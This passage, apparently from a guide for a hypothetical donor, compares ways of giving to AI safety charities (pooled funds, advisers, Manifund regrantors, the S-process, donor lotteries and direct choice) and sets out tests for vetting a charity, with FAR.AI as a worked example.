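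Coefficient Giving advises donors for free. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that it has no firm minimum but concentrates on major donors, so Ruth may not get much of its time. Its *Partner With Us* page says beginners can start with anything from a reading list to months of meetings with outside experts. Donors then receive a list of vetted grants every month, quarter or year. Its *Custom grant portfolios* mentions one private donor who picks AI safety and farm animal grants from such lists one at a time. Donors can pay the charities themselves or have Coefficient handle the contracts and reports.

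By November 2025 Coefficient had directed more than $300 million from outside donors, but most of it went to global health, and Coefficient has only a short record as an adviser on AI safety.

The weakness of this route is that the adviser decides which grants the donor sees. A donor who picks three grants from a list of ten may feel independent, but has never seen the proposals the adviser rejected. Ruth can partly correct for this by asking about two or three proposals that nearly made the list and why they were left out. If the reasons are about the adviser's own situation, such as a main donor who dislikes controversy, those proposals may suit her better than the ones on the list.

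### Regrantors

On Manifund, a donor can give directly to a project that has posted its plans there, or add money to the budget of a regrantor whose judgement they trust. The regrantor alone decides which projects to fund, and the money can arrive within days. Donors don't need to give a large sum. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000.

Everything on the platform is public, so Ruth can read a regrantor's past grants and look up what became of them before giving. A donor can learn more this way than through any other route. But some good projects can't apply in public, such as those that look for security flaws or talk privately with officials. A regrantor also needs nobody's agreement, and can therefore fund a friend or keep making the same mistake. Ruth's whole million would be too much for one regrantor, who would have to make about 39 grants of Manifund's usual size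 to spend it. She could reasonably give $50,000 to each of two or three regrantors who know different parts of the field.

### The S-process

The S-process lets several evaluators, called recommenders, direct one donor's money without having to agree. Jaan Tallinn's fund has used it for years. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each recommender states how much good each further dollar would do at each charity, and the donor likewise states how much they value each further dollar given on each recommender's advice. The recommenders discuss their numbers and revise them. Software then calculates the grants, and the donor can make final changes.

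Suppose a donor lets two recommenders, Asha and Ben, direct $150,000 each. The table shows how much each values a charity's first, second and third $50,000, whoever pays it.

| Charity | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Testing group | 10, 7, 4 | 8, 2, 1 |
| Training course | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Policy institute | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 6, 5 |

They take turns, and each gives $50,000 to whatever they now value most:

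1. Asha funds the testing group (10).
2. Ben funds the policy institute (9).
3. Asha gives the testing group its second $50,000 (7).
4. Ben would have liked to pay for the testing group's first $50,000 (8), but Asha has already done so. He gives the policy institute its second $50,000 (6).
5. Asha funds the course (6), because she values the testing group's third $50,000 at only 4.
6. Ben gives the policy institute its third $50,000 (5).

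The testing group receives $100,000, the course $50,000 and the policy institute $150,000. If the donor had averaged the two sets of values and funded the six highest, each charity would have received $100,000. The policy institute does better under the S-process because Ben values it highly and Asha's indifference doesn't stop him from funding it. The proposal that scored 5, 1 and 1 at the pooled fund would have a much better chance under this process.

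Ben was lucky that Asha paid for something he also wanted. If he had expected her to, he could have pretended not to care about the testing group and kept his money for the policy institute. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened the S-process to other donors this year, deals with this by making people who want to fund the same thing share the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Asha and Ben would then each pay $25,000 of the testing group's first $50,000. That would leave Asha $25,000 more for the course and Ben $25,000 less for the policy institute, so the grants would be $100,000, $75,000 and $125,000. A recommender can still gain by understating an interest, but the others see the numbers and can object.

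Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, wants donors who think they may well give at least $50,000 in a round. On top of their grants, donors pay 2 per cent to the evaluators who direct the money and 3 per cent to the platform, with lower rates for large donors. At the full rate, Ruth's $1 million would pay for $952,000 of grants and $48,000 of fees. She would see every application and almost every evaluation before committing anything. Habryka estimates that donors need two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they have to choose among the evaluators, and about 50 if they pick the charities directly.

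The platform plans to run a round every three months and make recommendations roughly two months after applications close. Donors then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who fails to. For urgent cases, a donor can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the project is then awarded $40,000 in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the budget.

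The S-process depends on the judgement of the recommenders who supply the numbers, and they are short of time. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written by someone who has been a recommender four times for Tallinn's fund, describes a 2026 round with more than 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours to judge them, or about nine minutes each before any meetings. The writer consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times as many, but still felt rushed and thought the process "was clearly breaking down". Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, which should help, but it also pays them by the dollar, which gives them a reason to court donors. The writer is an evaluator there and stands to earn the fee.

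### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery lets one donor direct enough money to make careful research worthwhile. Suppose 20 donors each contribute $50,000, creating a pot of $1 million. One of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole pot goes, and the charity that holds it pays the grants. Each donor has a 5 per cent chance of directing $1 million, so on average each still directs $50,000.

The donors gain by saving time. Each of the 20 might spend 50 hours choosing charities alone, or 1,000 hours in total, and none would get far beyond the basics. In the lottery, only the winner has to do the research, so if the winner spends 200 hours, the average is ten hours per donor. If that research leads to a choice 30 per cent better than any of them would have made alone, each $50,000 does as much good on average as $65,000 would have done without the lottery.

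A donor who enters the lottery with $50,000 has a 95 per cent chance of losing control of it and a 5 per cent chance of gaining control of $950,000 of other donors' money. The expected gain and loss are equal, though people often dislike the thought that a stranger will probably spend their money. A more serious problem is that the winner may not do the research, in which case nobody has done any. The winner can also give the money to a fund, which is sensible if the research supports it, but the result is the same as if everyone had given to the fund directly.

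*Donation guide* recommends lotteries to small donors, but a lottery runs only when someone organises it, and the organiser sets the fees, the deadline and the rules on publishing the result. Ruth would gain little from entering one, because she already has enough money to make research worth her time. Her $1 million would buy every ticket in a $1 million pot, or a 10 per cent chance of winning a $10 million pot.

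### Choosing directly

A donor who chooses directly pays no fee, needs nobody's approval and can send money the day they decide. They can stay anonymous or let the charity use their name. Candidates are easy to find. Coefficient's staff publish a list of suggestions for individual donors every giving season, Manifund's applications are open to anyone, and Tallinn's fund names the charities it has supported.

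A donor can also use the fund's 2025 list to attract more money to a charity. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if others give first. A donor interested in one of those charities should ask whether any of its pledge is still unclaimed.

The main danger is adverse selection, as 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* calls it. A project may still need money because several funders have looked at it and said no for good reasons. Suppose 100 small projects need money, of which 30 are good and 70 weak. Professional funders support 24 of the good ones and, by mistake, 14 of the weak ones. Only six of the remaining 62 are good, so a donor who picks one at random has about a one in ten chance of choosing a good project, compared with three in ten from the original 100. Ruth should therefore ask every applicant which funders have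 turned them down and why, and then check the answer with those funders.

A private donor does best where they know something that the funders don't. Someone who has worked with a researcher for three years knows more about that person than a grantmaker can learn in a week. Private donors can also act quickly. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and started a new organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower. A colleague with money could have made the same grant in an evening.

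### The shortage of grantmakers

Most of these routes depend on the same few people. Hazell, who made AI policy grants at Coefficient for two and a half years, estimates that there are 30 to 60 grantmakers, though he admits the estimate took him 20 minutes. He gets 70 to 90 if he includes managers and advisers. He regularly saw proposals wait too long or get rejected, even though they looked good enough to fund, because nobody had time to examine them. In early 2026 Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance projects, partly to free staff for starting new organisations.

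Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote this to attract applicants, so it may be a little optimistic. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other work. If the new hire does too, they will have roughly 1,200 hours a year for grants, which at $30 million is $25,000 an hour. If Ruth spends 50 hours on her million, she will give away $20,000 an hour. She can therefore spend slightly more time on each dollar than a professional can, though an hour of a professional's time is worth a good deal more than an hour of hers.

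In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Muehlhauser why well-known organisations still needed money if it was going unspent for lack of grantmakers. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Tallinn's fund, he pointed out, hires people for a month or two, sometimes including him, to move millions of dollars to such groups on common-sense grounds. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, Tallinn's fund should stop. Another reader noted that Coefficient had supported almost all five, mostly within the past year.

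Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money, and each has a different consequence for someone like Ruth.

Some organisations want a smaller share of their income to come from Coefficient, but money from other sources is scarcer. This is the strongest argument for private donations, though Ruth needs to find out whether her job would make these organisations reluctant to take her money.

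Other organisations could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Ruth should usually pass them over, unless she has a specific reason to think Coefficient is wrong, such as greater faith in public campaigns.

Sometimes an organisation has found a new use for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Ruth can ask the organisation what has changed. If it has found a strong candidate who needs an offer this month, $150,000 from Ruth might let it hire that person, when the next Coefficient grant would come too late.

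The last group is waiting in Coefficient's queue. A private gift to this group mostly makes the money arrive sooner, which can be valuable when AI is moving quickly. But Ruth could offer a smaller sum to cover the wait instead of paying for the whole grant.

A charity may not know which reason applies to it, so Ruth should ask Coefficient as well. Muehlhauser added that he sometimes has private information that makes him doubt a group Tallinn's fund supports.

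He also explained that most of the new staff time on his team would go into planning and into finding founders for organisations that don't yet exist, which takes much longer than judging applications. This answers part of Alexander's question well, since a temporary evaluator can't do that work in a month. But the third and fourth reasons are just delays in judging familiar organisations, and Alexander seems right that part-time evaluators could help with those. In the meantime, private donors can do some of the judging.

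### How good are the professionals?

According to a profile by 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use rough calculations for narrower questions, such as how likely a bill is to pass. 80,000 Hours is well placed to know this, but it has a reason to describe grantmakers favourably, because Coefficient is its main funder and the profile's author used to work there.

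A former head of an AI policy advocacy group attacked this informality in 2025. The critic checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grant staff at five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) and found only six people with any experience in philanthropy or non-profits outside effective altruism. One had been a fundraiser for a decade, three had worked for ordinary non-profits for a few years and two had held brief, unrelated jobs. As far as the critic could tell, none of the staff had made grants at a traditional foundation.

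The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew the scoring in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the number of flats it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored the parts that couldn't be counted. But the critic had never learned how much legislation or press coverage Open Philanthropy expected in return for $2 million. All five funders received the article a week before publication. Several sent corrections, but the critic thought none affected the main point.

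The census is good evidence of where these people have worked, but not of how well they choose. Nobody has shown that staff from traditional foundations pick better AI safety charities, and prevented catastrophes are harder to count than flats. The claim that funders use no formal criteria is not true of the ARM Fund, which publishes its criteria and scoring scale, though not how many points each criterion is worth. The critic's best argument is that an AI safety grantmaker may work for ten years without finding out which grants helped, whereas a malaria funder can see whether deaths fell and change its methods. Written criteria wouldn't solve that problem, but they would let someone check later whether the things a funder valued had anything to do with success.

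Funders usually defend their records with examples, but a donor can't tell from individual successes or failures how often grants succeed. Coefficient's favourite example is the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. A commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal countered with the same funder's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked terrible in hindsight. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't count those successes in his favour.

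In 2021, the researcher Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He left out five because he had a possible conflict of interest, and covered the other 23, worth about $800,000.

| Outcome, in Sempere's judgement | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less good than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
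| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (about two-thirds) met or beat expectations. If all six grants in the last row failed, the share falls to just under half. Those six included some of the largest, so more than a third of the money went to work whose results he couldn't find. The review is one person's opinion of a small sample, and the fund has changed managers since. It also measures each grant against what one could have expected of it, so a fund that makes modest grants can score well without achieving much. The most useful comparison would be with applicants the fund turned down. If half of them also did as well as expected, the managers' judgement would have added little.

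Giving What We Can checked how funds make decisions rather than what their grants achieved. In 2023 it evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund by questioning the managers and reading their reasoning for some of the grants. It recommended both and divided its own fund for catastrophic risks equally between them, which suggests it had no strong reason to prefer either. This kind of review can catch careless reasoning and undisclosed conflicts of interest, but it can't show that careful reasoning leads to good grants. The 2023 evaluation is also weak evidence about a fund that is now in transition or an adviser whose spending has grown many times over.

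GiveWiki, a platform that ranks charities by who supports them, tried to identify the donors with the best records and follow them. It collected the donations of 220 donors to 88 projects, added some later judgements of the projects' results, and gave each donor a score. A project's score then depended on how many donors backed it and how highly those donors scored. In 2023, FAR.AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center ranked highest.

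The ranking hardly separates the leaders, since 22 projects scored between 186 and 213. It also included little information about how much money each project still needed. A more serious problem is that only 36 donors supplied their own records, and most of the remaining data came from the published grants of large funders such as Open Philanthropy. The ranking therefore mostly reflects the large funders' judgement and is a poor way to check it. GiveWiki acknowledged this and pointed out a few projects, including the Center for Reducing Suffering, that scored nearly as high with little or no professional funding.

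Experienced judges can disagree widely about which charities to fund, as the 2025 round of Tallinn's fund shows. It had 12 recommenders in three groups. The six in the main group directed $12,000 to PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in living and social systems, while the three in a group concerned with freedom directed $1,002,000 to it. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA, the main group directed $1,423,000 and the freedom group $77,000. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because once one group has paid for a project, the others have less reason to. But a charity's income from such a round can still depend heavily on who the judges are.

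Two of the main group's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. The same list shows that MIRI received $1,607,000 in the round, but only $46,000 from their group. This is mildly reassuring, because it is what one would expect if the two had stayed out of decisions about MIRI.

None of this shows that professionals choose much better than a careful amateur would. But they see far more applications, know which founders have quarrelled with their staff, and can ask another funder why it turned an applicant down. That probably makes them a better choice than Ruth in her first ten hours. It is less clear that they would still be better after she had spent 100 hours on a part of the field she already knew.

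### Matching the route to the donor

The table shows what each route requires of a donor. The hours for Lightcone Commons are Habryka's estimates, those for funds come from *Donation guide*, and the rest are rough guesses.

| Route | Sums it suits | Donor's hours | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Any | Less than 1 | Depends on the managers |
| Adviser | $100,000 a year or more | 5 to 20 | Weeks to months |
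| Regrantor on Manifund | Up to about $100,000 each | 5 to 10 | Days to weeks |
| S-process, through Lightcone Commons | $50,000 a round or more | 2 to 50, depending on how much the donor defers | Quarterly rounds |
| Donor lottery | Up to about a tenth of the pot | Less than 1, or about 200 for the winner | Months after the draw |
| Direct choice | Any sum the donor has time to research | 50 or more | As fast as the donor likes |

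Ruth can use almost any row of the table. Suppose she can spare about 60 hours before next summer and has decided to give $200,000 this winter and the other $800,000 later. For the $200,000, she could spend ten hours choosing two or three evaluators in the Lightcone Commons round that should produce recommendations in late January. At the full rate, about $9,500 of that money would go to fees. In return, she could read several experienced people's arguments about the same applications, which is her quickest way to learn. She should tell the evaluators where she works, so that they can steer her money away from charities that would refuse it.

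That leaves 50 hours for the $800,000. If one evaluator's reasoning has impressed her, she can let that person direct most of the money and use the remaining time to examine one or two charities herself. If her job leaves her only five hours, she should talk to Longview or choose a fund, and accept that she will know less about where the money went.

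## Examining a charity before giving

Ruth has about 50 hours to examine one or two charities before she gives away her remaining $800,000 next summer. Eight tests cover most of what she needs to know. She can do the first few mostly by reading, and she can stop examining a charity if it fails one of them badly.

| Test | Question | Who or what can answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Who has to do what before this work makes AI safer? | Strategy document, director | The last step is "inform policy", with nobody named |
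| People | Have they done something like this before? | Former colleagues the charity didn't suggest | The person with the record has left |
| Output | What have they finished, and who used it? | The work itself, and its supposed users | A list of meetings and downloads |
| Alternatives | Who would do the work if the charity closed? | Similar groups, safety staff at AI companies | AI companies already have teams on it |
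| Room for more funding | What would the next $100,000 pay for, and how long will current money last? | Latest accounts, budget, pending grants | The answer is the same for any sum |
| Harm | How could this make things worse? | Someone who dislikes the charity's approach | The director can't think of a way |
| Governance | Who can dismiss the director, who pays, and how do staff fare? | Board list, conflict policy, former employees | Leavers sign promises not to criticise |
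| Openness | What failed, and what changed afterwards? | Annual reviews, director | Every project succeeded |

A donor should first make sure she has the right charity, because some have similar names. The AI Policy Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, are separate organisations. If she searches for AI safety on Charity Navigator, an American site that rates charities, she may find Ai Safety Limited, which has no stated mission and appears on California's list of charities with delinquent registrations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz names each group's leader in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) so that readers can check which group he means.

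### Getting useful answers

Charities with vague theories of change often produce vague reports. Michael Dickens, a private donor, complained in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) about policy papers whose recommendations nobody could oppose, such as a call for regulators to have enough expertise. Ruth can test a recommendation by asking whether anyone would defend its opposite. If no one would, the paper is unlikely to change an official's mind.

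Some donors judge a charity mostly by its people. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes a $100,000 gift to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, made largely out of respect for Oliver Habryka's thinking and judgement. That can work for someone who has followed a person's work for years. Ruth hasn't, so she should phone two people who have worked with the director. She should also check who still works there. Mowshowitz was impressed by the head of Safer AI, which works on safety specifications and European policy, but the head then left to start a company. Mowshowitz wrote that the group needed a fresh evaluation before anyone gave it a substantial sum.

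The supposed users of a charity's work are a better source on its usefulness than the charity itself. To assess the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Mowshowitz asked a contact with experience in the UK government, who confirmed that it had helped with some good things. Ruth can also ask any official or company that a charity claims to have influenced.

Her job gives her an advantage on the fourth test. Without revealing anything confidential, she can ask safety researchers she knows whether they would use a charity's results and whether companies would do the work anyway. If several companies already have teams on the problem, the charity has to offer something they can't, such as freedom to publish embarrassing findings.

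An excellent charity may not need Ruth's money. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, was Mowshowitz's favorite of the 2024 applicants with whom he had no conflict of interest, but by late 2025 it needed no more funding. When Ruth reads a charity's accounts, she should leave out money that donors have reserved for later projects. A charity with $3 million in the bank and costs of $1 million a year seems to have enough for three years, but if $1.8 million of that is for a project starting in 2028, the rest will last about 14 months. As a rough guide, reserves of less than six months are an emergency, and reserves of more than two years need an explanation.

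The ARM Fund screens applications especially for work that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. Campaigns can also backfire. Dickens gave most of his 2024 donations to PauseAI US, but a commenter on his post thought the group would probably do more harm than good because it couldn't avoid actions that might backfire badly. The commenter had his own project to fund, so Ruth shouldn't take his word for it, but she should raise the objection with PauseAI and judge its answer.

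Tax filings can reveal conflicts of interest. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 71 per cent and OpenAI's non-profit gave $333,333. OpenAI's grant might worry a donor, but it doesn't seem to have silenced the center, which in 2024 helped promote SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. About a fifth of the money came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, so the filings may not name the original donors and Ruth would have to ask the center about them.

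Written policies are a start. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to policies on pay, conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and harassment. Ruth should ask any charity with such policies when someone last recused themselves under the conflict-of-interest policy, and ask former staff whether anyone used the harassment policy and what happened next.

A charity's openness is easiest to see when the charity loses something by being open. Zach Stein-Perlman monitors AI companies' safety records on a website called AI Lab Watch. In late 2025 he wasn't accepting donations for the site because he wasn't sure it was the best thing for him to work on. Turning down money for that reason makes a director's other claims easier to believe.

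### How the tests differ by type of charity

The table divides 100 points among the tests for four types of charity. The numbers are only a rough guide.

| Test | Research group | Model tester | Policy group | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| People | 25 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Output | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Alternatives | 15 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Room for more funding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
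| Harm | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Governance | 5 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Openness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Governance matters most for a charity that tests AI models, because its results are useless if nobody trusts them. A research group can be badly run and still produce a proof or experiment that other people can check. Ruth should ask a testing charity for the terms on which developers give it access to their models, and ask whether those developers can stop it from publishing.

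A policy group's output gets few points because outsiders can see little of it. For example, a bill's best clause may come from a conversation that both sides keep private. Mowshowitz thinks most think tanks waste most of their money, even by the standards of people who share their aims, and he looks for people with a record of getting things done. Harm gets more points for policy groups than for any other kind of charity, because a clumsy campaign can turn a legislator against the whole subject.

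The main question about a training programme is what its students would have done without it. Mowshowitz also worries that such programmes supply AI companies with people who then make the models more powerful, so Ruth should ask where the graduates work now and what they do there.

A donor shouldn't fund a charity that fails badly on one test, even if its total score is high. If a charity that evaluates AI models scores 90 but has hidden a payment from an AI developer, she should give it nothing.

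### Why ordinary charity ratings help little

The overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes on administration and fundraising, can mislead donors to AI safety, though donors to other causes often look at it first. Suppose two charities that test AI models each spend $2 million a year. One spends $200,000 (10 per cent) on overheads and keeps developers' secrets on ordinary laptops. The other spends $500,000 (25 per cent), including on lawyers and security staff, and developers give it access to their unreleased models. A donor who goes by the ratio will choose the first charity, even though it can't get access to those models.

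The ratio also depends on how a charity divides salaries between programmes and overheads. Charity Navigator explains that if an employee earns $50,000 and spends 60 per cent of their time on programmes, $30,000 counts as programme spending. A director who reports spending most of the week on research therefore adds little to overheads.

Charity Navigator has stopped scoring the administrative and fundraising ratios. *Giving with Confidence* (2026) describes its new system, which has 49 measures in four areas: finance and accountability, impact, leadership, and workplace culture. But a charity needs at least three electronically filed tax returns from the past six years to get a rating, and many AI safety groups are too young to have them. The site doesn't rate FAR.AI, MATS or CivAI, which builds demonstrations of AI's dangers.

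Charity Navigator scores Redwood Research, which received more than $36 million in a single grant last year, on a handful of administrative details. Redwood lists its website on its tax form, has a record-keeping policy and reports no serious misuse of its assets, but it hasn't posted the tax form on its website. These details wouldn't help Ruth decide whether Redwood's research on AI control is any good.

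Even a top rating may be a poor measure of a charity's results. After the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii, Charity Navigator promoted 26 four-star charities to its users. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator Aims High, Falls Short* found that 16 had earned their stars for finance and accountability alone. Only four had an impact score. One of these was the American Red Cross, which got full marks for impact based on old data about its blood-donation programme. Charity Navigator says its new system can measure the impact of more kinds of charity, partly by adding success stories. Since a charity can pick its best story, this probably won't help donors much in judging AI safety charities.

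The financial data are also slow to arrive. Charities often file their returns 8 to 10 months after the end of the financial year, and Charity Navigator receives them 3 or 4 months later, so the newest figures are about a year old when they appear. An AI safety group that doubles in size every year will be about twice as big as it was in the figures used for its rating.

Ruth should still spend a minute or two on the site, since it can show that a charity has lost its tax exemption or reported a theft.

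### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means backing projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed enough to make up for the rest. The ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm. It gives the example of a niche policy proposal that may be completely ignored but could influence national governments.

Suppose a fund makes ten grants of $100,000, each with a one in ten chance of doing $2 million worth of good. On average nine fail, but the fund does $2 million worth of good for $1 million. As the ARM Fund acknowledges, the comparison with venture capital doesn't hold when a grant does harm, because an investor can't lose more than they invested. If one of the nine failures does $1.5 million worth of damage, the fund does only $500,000 worth of good overall for its $1 million.

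Critics object that hits-based giving can excuse any result. If a fund expects nine grants in ten to fail and all ten fail, it can blame bad luck, and it may be right, since this would happen 35 per cent of the time if its estimate were correct. Thirty straight failures would happen only 4 per cent of the time, so by then donors should stop believing the fund. But if the fund says it expects one success in a hundred, 100 straight failures would happen 37 per cent of the time. Donors would have to see about 300 before the chance fell to 5 per cent, and by then it might be too late to choose a better fund.

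This is a good objection to any fund that won't say in advance how often it expects to succeed and what success would look like. If a fund does say, the public can see when it was wrong. Donors can also examine the failures to see whether people did what they promised and whether anyone learned anything. The ARM Fund's team backed Robert Miles's explainer videos partly to learn whether that approach could work, which they would also have learned if the videos had failed.

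Long shots suit a fund that makes hundreds of grants better than they suit a donor who makes two. If Ruth gives $400,000 to each of two projects with a one in ten chance of success, there is an 81 per cent chance that both will fail. That needn't bother her if she cares only about the average outcome, but she will learn almost nothing about her judgement from the result.

### Published reviews

From 2016 to 2021, a writer known as Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations, judging technical groups mostly by their recent papers. Readers could look up the papers and disagree with the assessments. The method works badly for policy groups, whose best work may never be published, and the field now publishes more each year than one person could read.

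Mowshowitz's review covers a much wider range of groups, and he had better access to them. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025, he had seen many of their applications and could ask other recommenders what they thought. He sorts the charities by how confident he is in them and how much money they could use. He admits he couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant and had to use rules of thumb. The haste sometimes shows. For example, he lists the Existential Risk Observatory at medium confidence but writes underneath that he has lowered his confidence to low.

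Mowshowitz leaves out charities he considers poor choices, but also some that asked not to appear and others he had no time to examine, so readers can infer very little from a charity's absence. He lists his own charity first and makes Lightcone his top choice, despite long-standing relationships with everyone involved there. He discloses both conflicts. A bigger problem is that his praise for several policy groups depends on private information, which readers have to take on trust.

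Dickens works almost entirely from public material. In 2024 he spent an hour or two on each of 28 organisations, and stopped researching one as soon as he found a reason not to donate to it. He publishes his negative verdicts, which makes him more useful than Mowshowitz for ruling out a charity. But he didn't show the charities his drafts, and after publishing he had to correct his account of MIRI's work with policymakers. He discloses that he has friends at METR and Palisade Research.

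Dickens also bases his own donations on his conclusions. He planned to give $40,000 in 2024, including $30,000 to PauseAI US, and another $40,000 to PauseAI US in 2025. As a rule of thumb, he avoids anything that Open Philanthropy has funded, because he distrusts its judgement on AI policy. This makes him more independent of the field's largest funder than almost anyone else who reviews these charities, but it could also lead him to reject a good group just because Open Philanthropy had funded it.

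Some recommendations are less independent than they look. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* argues for METR partly on the basis of its leaders' careers, but Giving What We Can doesn't evaluate individual charities and relied on others' research. Longview had already given METR a grant, so a donor who hears both organisations praise METR may be hearing only one opinion.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Dickens seems to have published a 2026 edition yet. The evaluations on Lightcone Commons are the nearest substitute.

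### Why reviewers disagree about METR and The Future Society

Mowshowitz calls METR the gold standard for outside testing of dangerous AI abilities and gives it his highest confidence rating. Dickens put it among the groups he might fund if he had a lot more money. He doubted that METR's tests would stop a dangerous model, because companies often refused it access and would probably interpret any ambiguous result in their own favour. He saw more promise in the possibility that governments would base safety laws on METR's methods. But he wants a pause in AI development now, whatever the tests show.

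The two reviewers could disagree about funding METR even if they agreed completely about the quality of its work, because they disagree about whether AI development should continue until somebody finds a specific danger. Dickens's point about access looks weaker since OpenAI brought in METR's researchers after this summer's attack on Hugging Face, but his main argument doesn't depend on that point. A donor who expects governments to act only when they have evidence of danger should side with Mowshowitz, and one who wants an immediate pause has better places to give.

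METR refuses money from the AI companies so that people will believe its results. Mowshowitz therefore seems wrong to say that in an ideal world those companies would pay for it.

Mowshowitz and Dickens also disagree, for a different reason, about The Future Society, which works on AI standards and policy in Europe and elsewhere. Mowshowitz has high confidence in it because credible sources told him that it got some coverage of the most advanced general models into the European Union's AI Act. He also credits it with substantially improving the EU's code of practice for AI companies. Dickens wouldn't fund it. He read some of its reports and found almost nothing about the risk of extinction, and he thought some of its technical advice was naive.

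Dickens and Mowshowitz disagree here about what counts as evidence. Dickens assumes that a group with weak public reports won't do better in private, while Mowshowitz trusts people who say they know what The Future Society achieved. Dickens's evidence is easier to check, but he wrote his review before the code of practice was finished, and a group trying to persuade European officials may have good reasons not to write about extinction. Mowshowitz doesn't name his sources, so readers can't tell whether they had an interest in the group's success. Ruth could settle much of this by asking two people who helped draft the code which passages changed because of The Future Society. If neither can name one, she should side with Dickens.

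### Examining FAR.AI

Ruth can begin the tests on FAR.AI, a Californian research group, using public information. According to its mission statement on Charity Navigator, it develops research that is too expensive for universities but not yet ready for companies to commercialise. This clearly explains why the work needs a charity, but not how the results would reach the people who build AI systems. Ruth should ask Adam Gleave, the chief executive, for an example of a developer that changed something because of FAR.AI's research.

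Others confirmed to Mowshowitz that the group does serious work, though he gives it only medium confidence. Ruth is an engineer, so she can go further by picking two recent papers to read and asking colleagues whether their company would have done the same research.

According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its 2024 tax filing, FAR.AI had income of $24.3 million, spent $8.6 million and had accumulated $22.5 million. At that rate of spending, it could have kept going for 31 months without another donation. Yet Mowshowitz wrote in late 2025 that FAR.AI was "definitely still funding constrained".

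Both could be true. American charities generally record a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year they receive it, so some of the $22.5 million may be for later work. FAR.AI may also have been planning to grow. If it doubled its spending, the same money would last about 16 months. It has also announced more than $30 million of support from several funders, some of which may already be in the 2024 figures. Ruth needs FAR.AI's current budget, the amount it can spend freely, and a list of what it would do with more money.

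She should also get the original tax return. Impala's *FAR AI INC* gives the same income but a budget of $7.1 million, which would extend the reserve to 38 months. Impala says FAR.AI was founded in 2022, but Longterm Wiki dates its tax exemption to November 2020. ChatGPT wrote Impala's summary, and Impala warns that it may contain mistakes. Impala also reports that no single funder provides half or more of FAR.AI's income. If so, FAR.AI probably doesn't need Ruth's gift to limit its reliance on any one funder.

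To assess the risk of harm, she should ask how FAR.AI decides whether to publish research that would also help companies build more powerful models. To assess governance, she should ask about its support from the industry-backed AI Safety Fund and its policy on gifts from AI companies' employees, though both matter less for a research group than for a model tester. Mowshowitz says FAR.AI takes a hits-based approach to research, so some of its projects should have failed by now. If Gleave can't name any, either the group is taking fewer risks than it claims or he isn't being frank.

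All this would take Ruth about 15 hours, including the calls. The public evidence about the research is good enough to justify the calls, but she shouldn't send FAR.AI $400,000 based on accounts from 2024. If Gleave can describe a good project that won't start without her money, the large reserve is no longer a reason to refuse.

### Agreeing the terms of a gift

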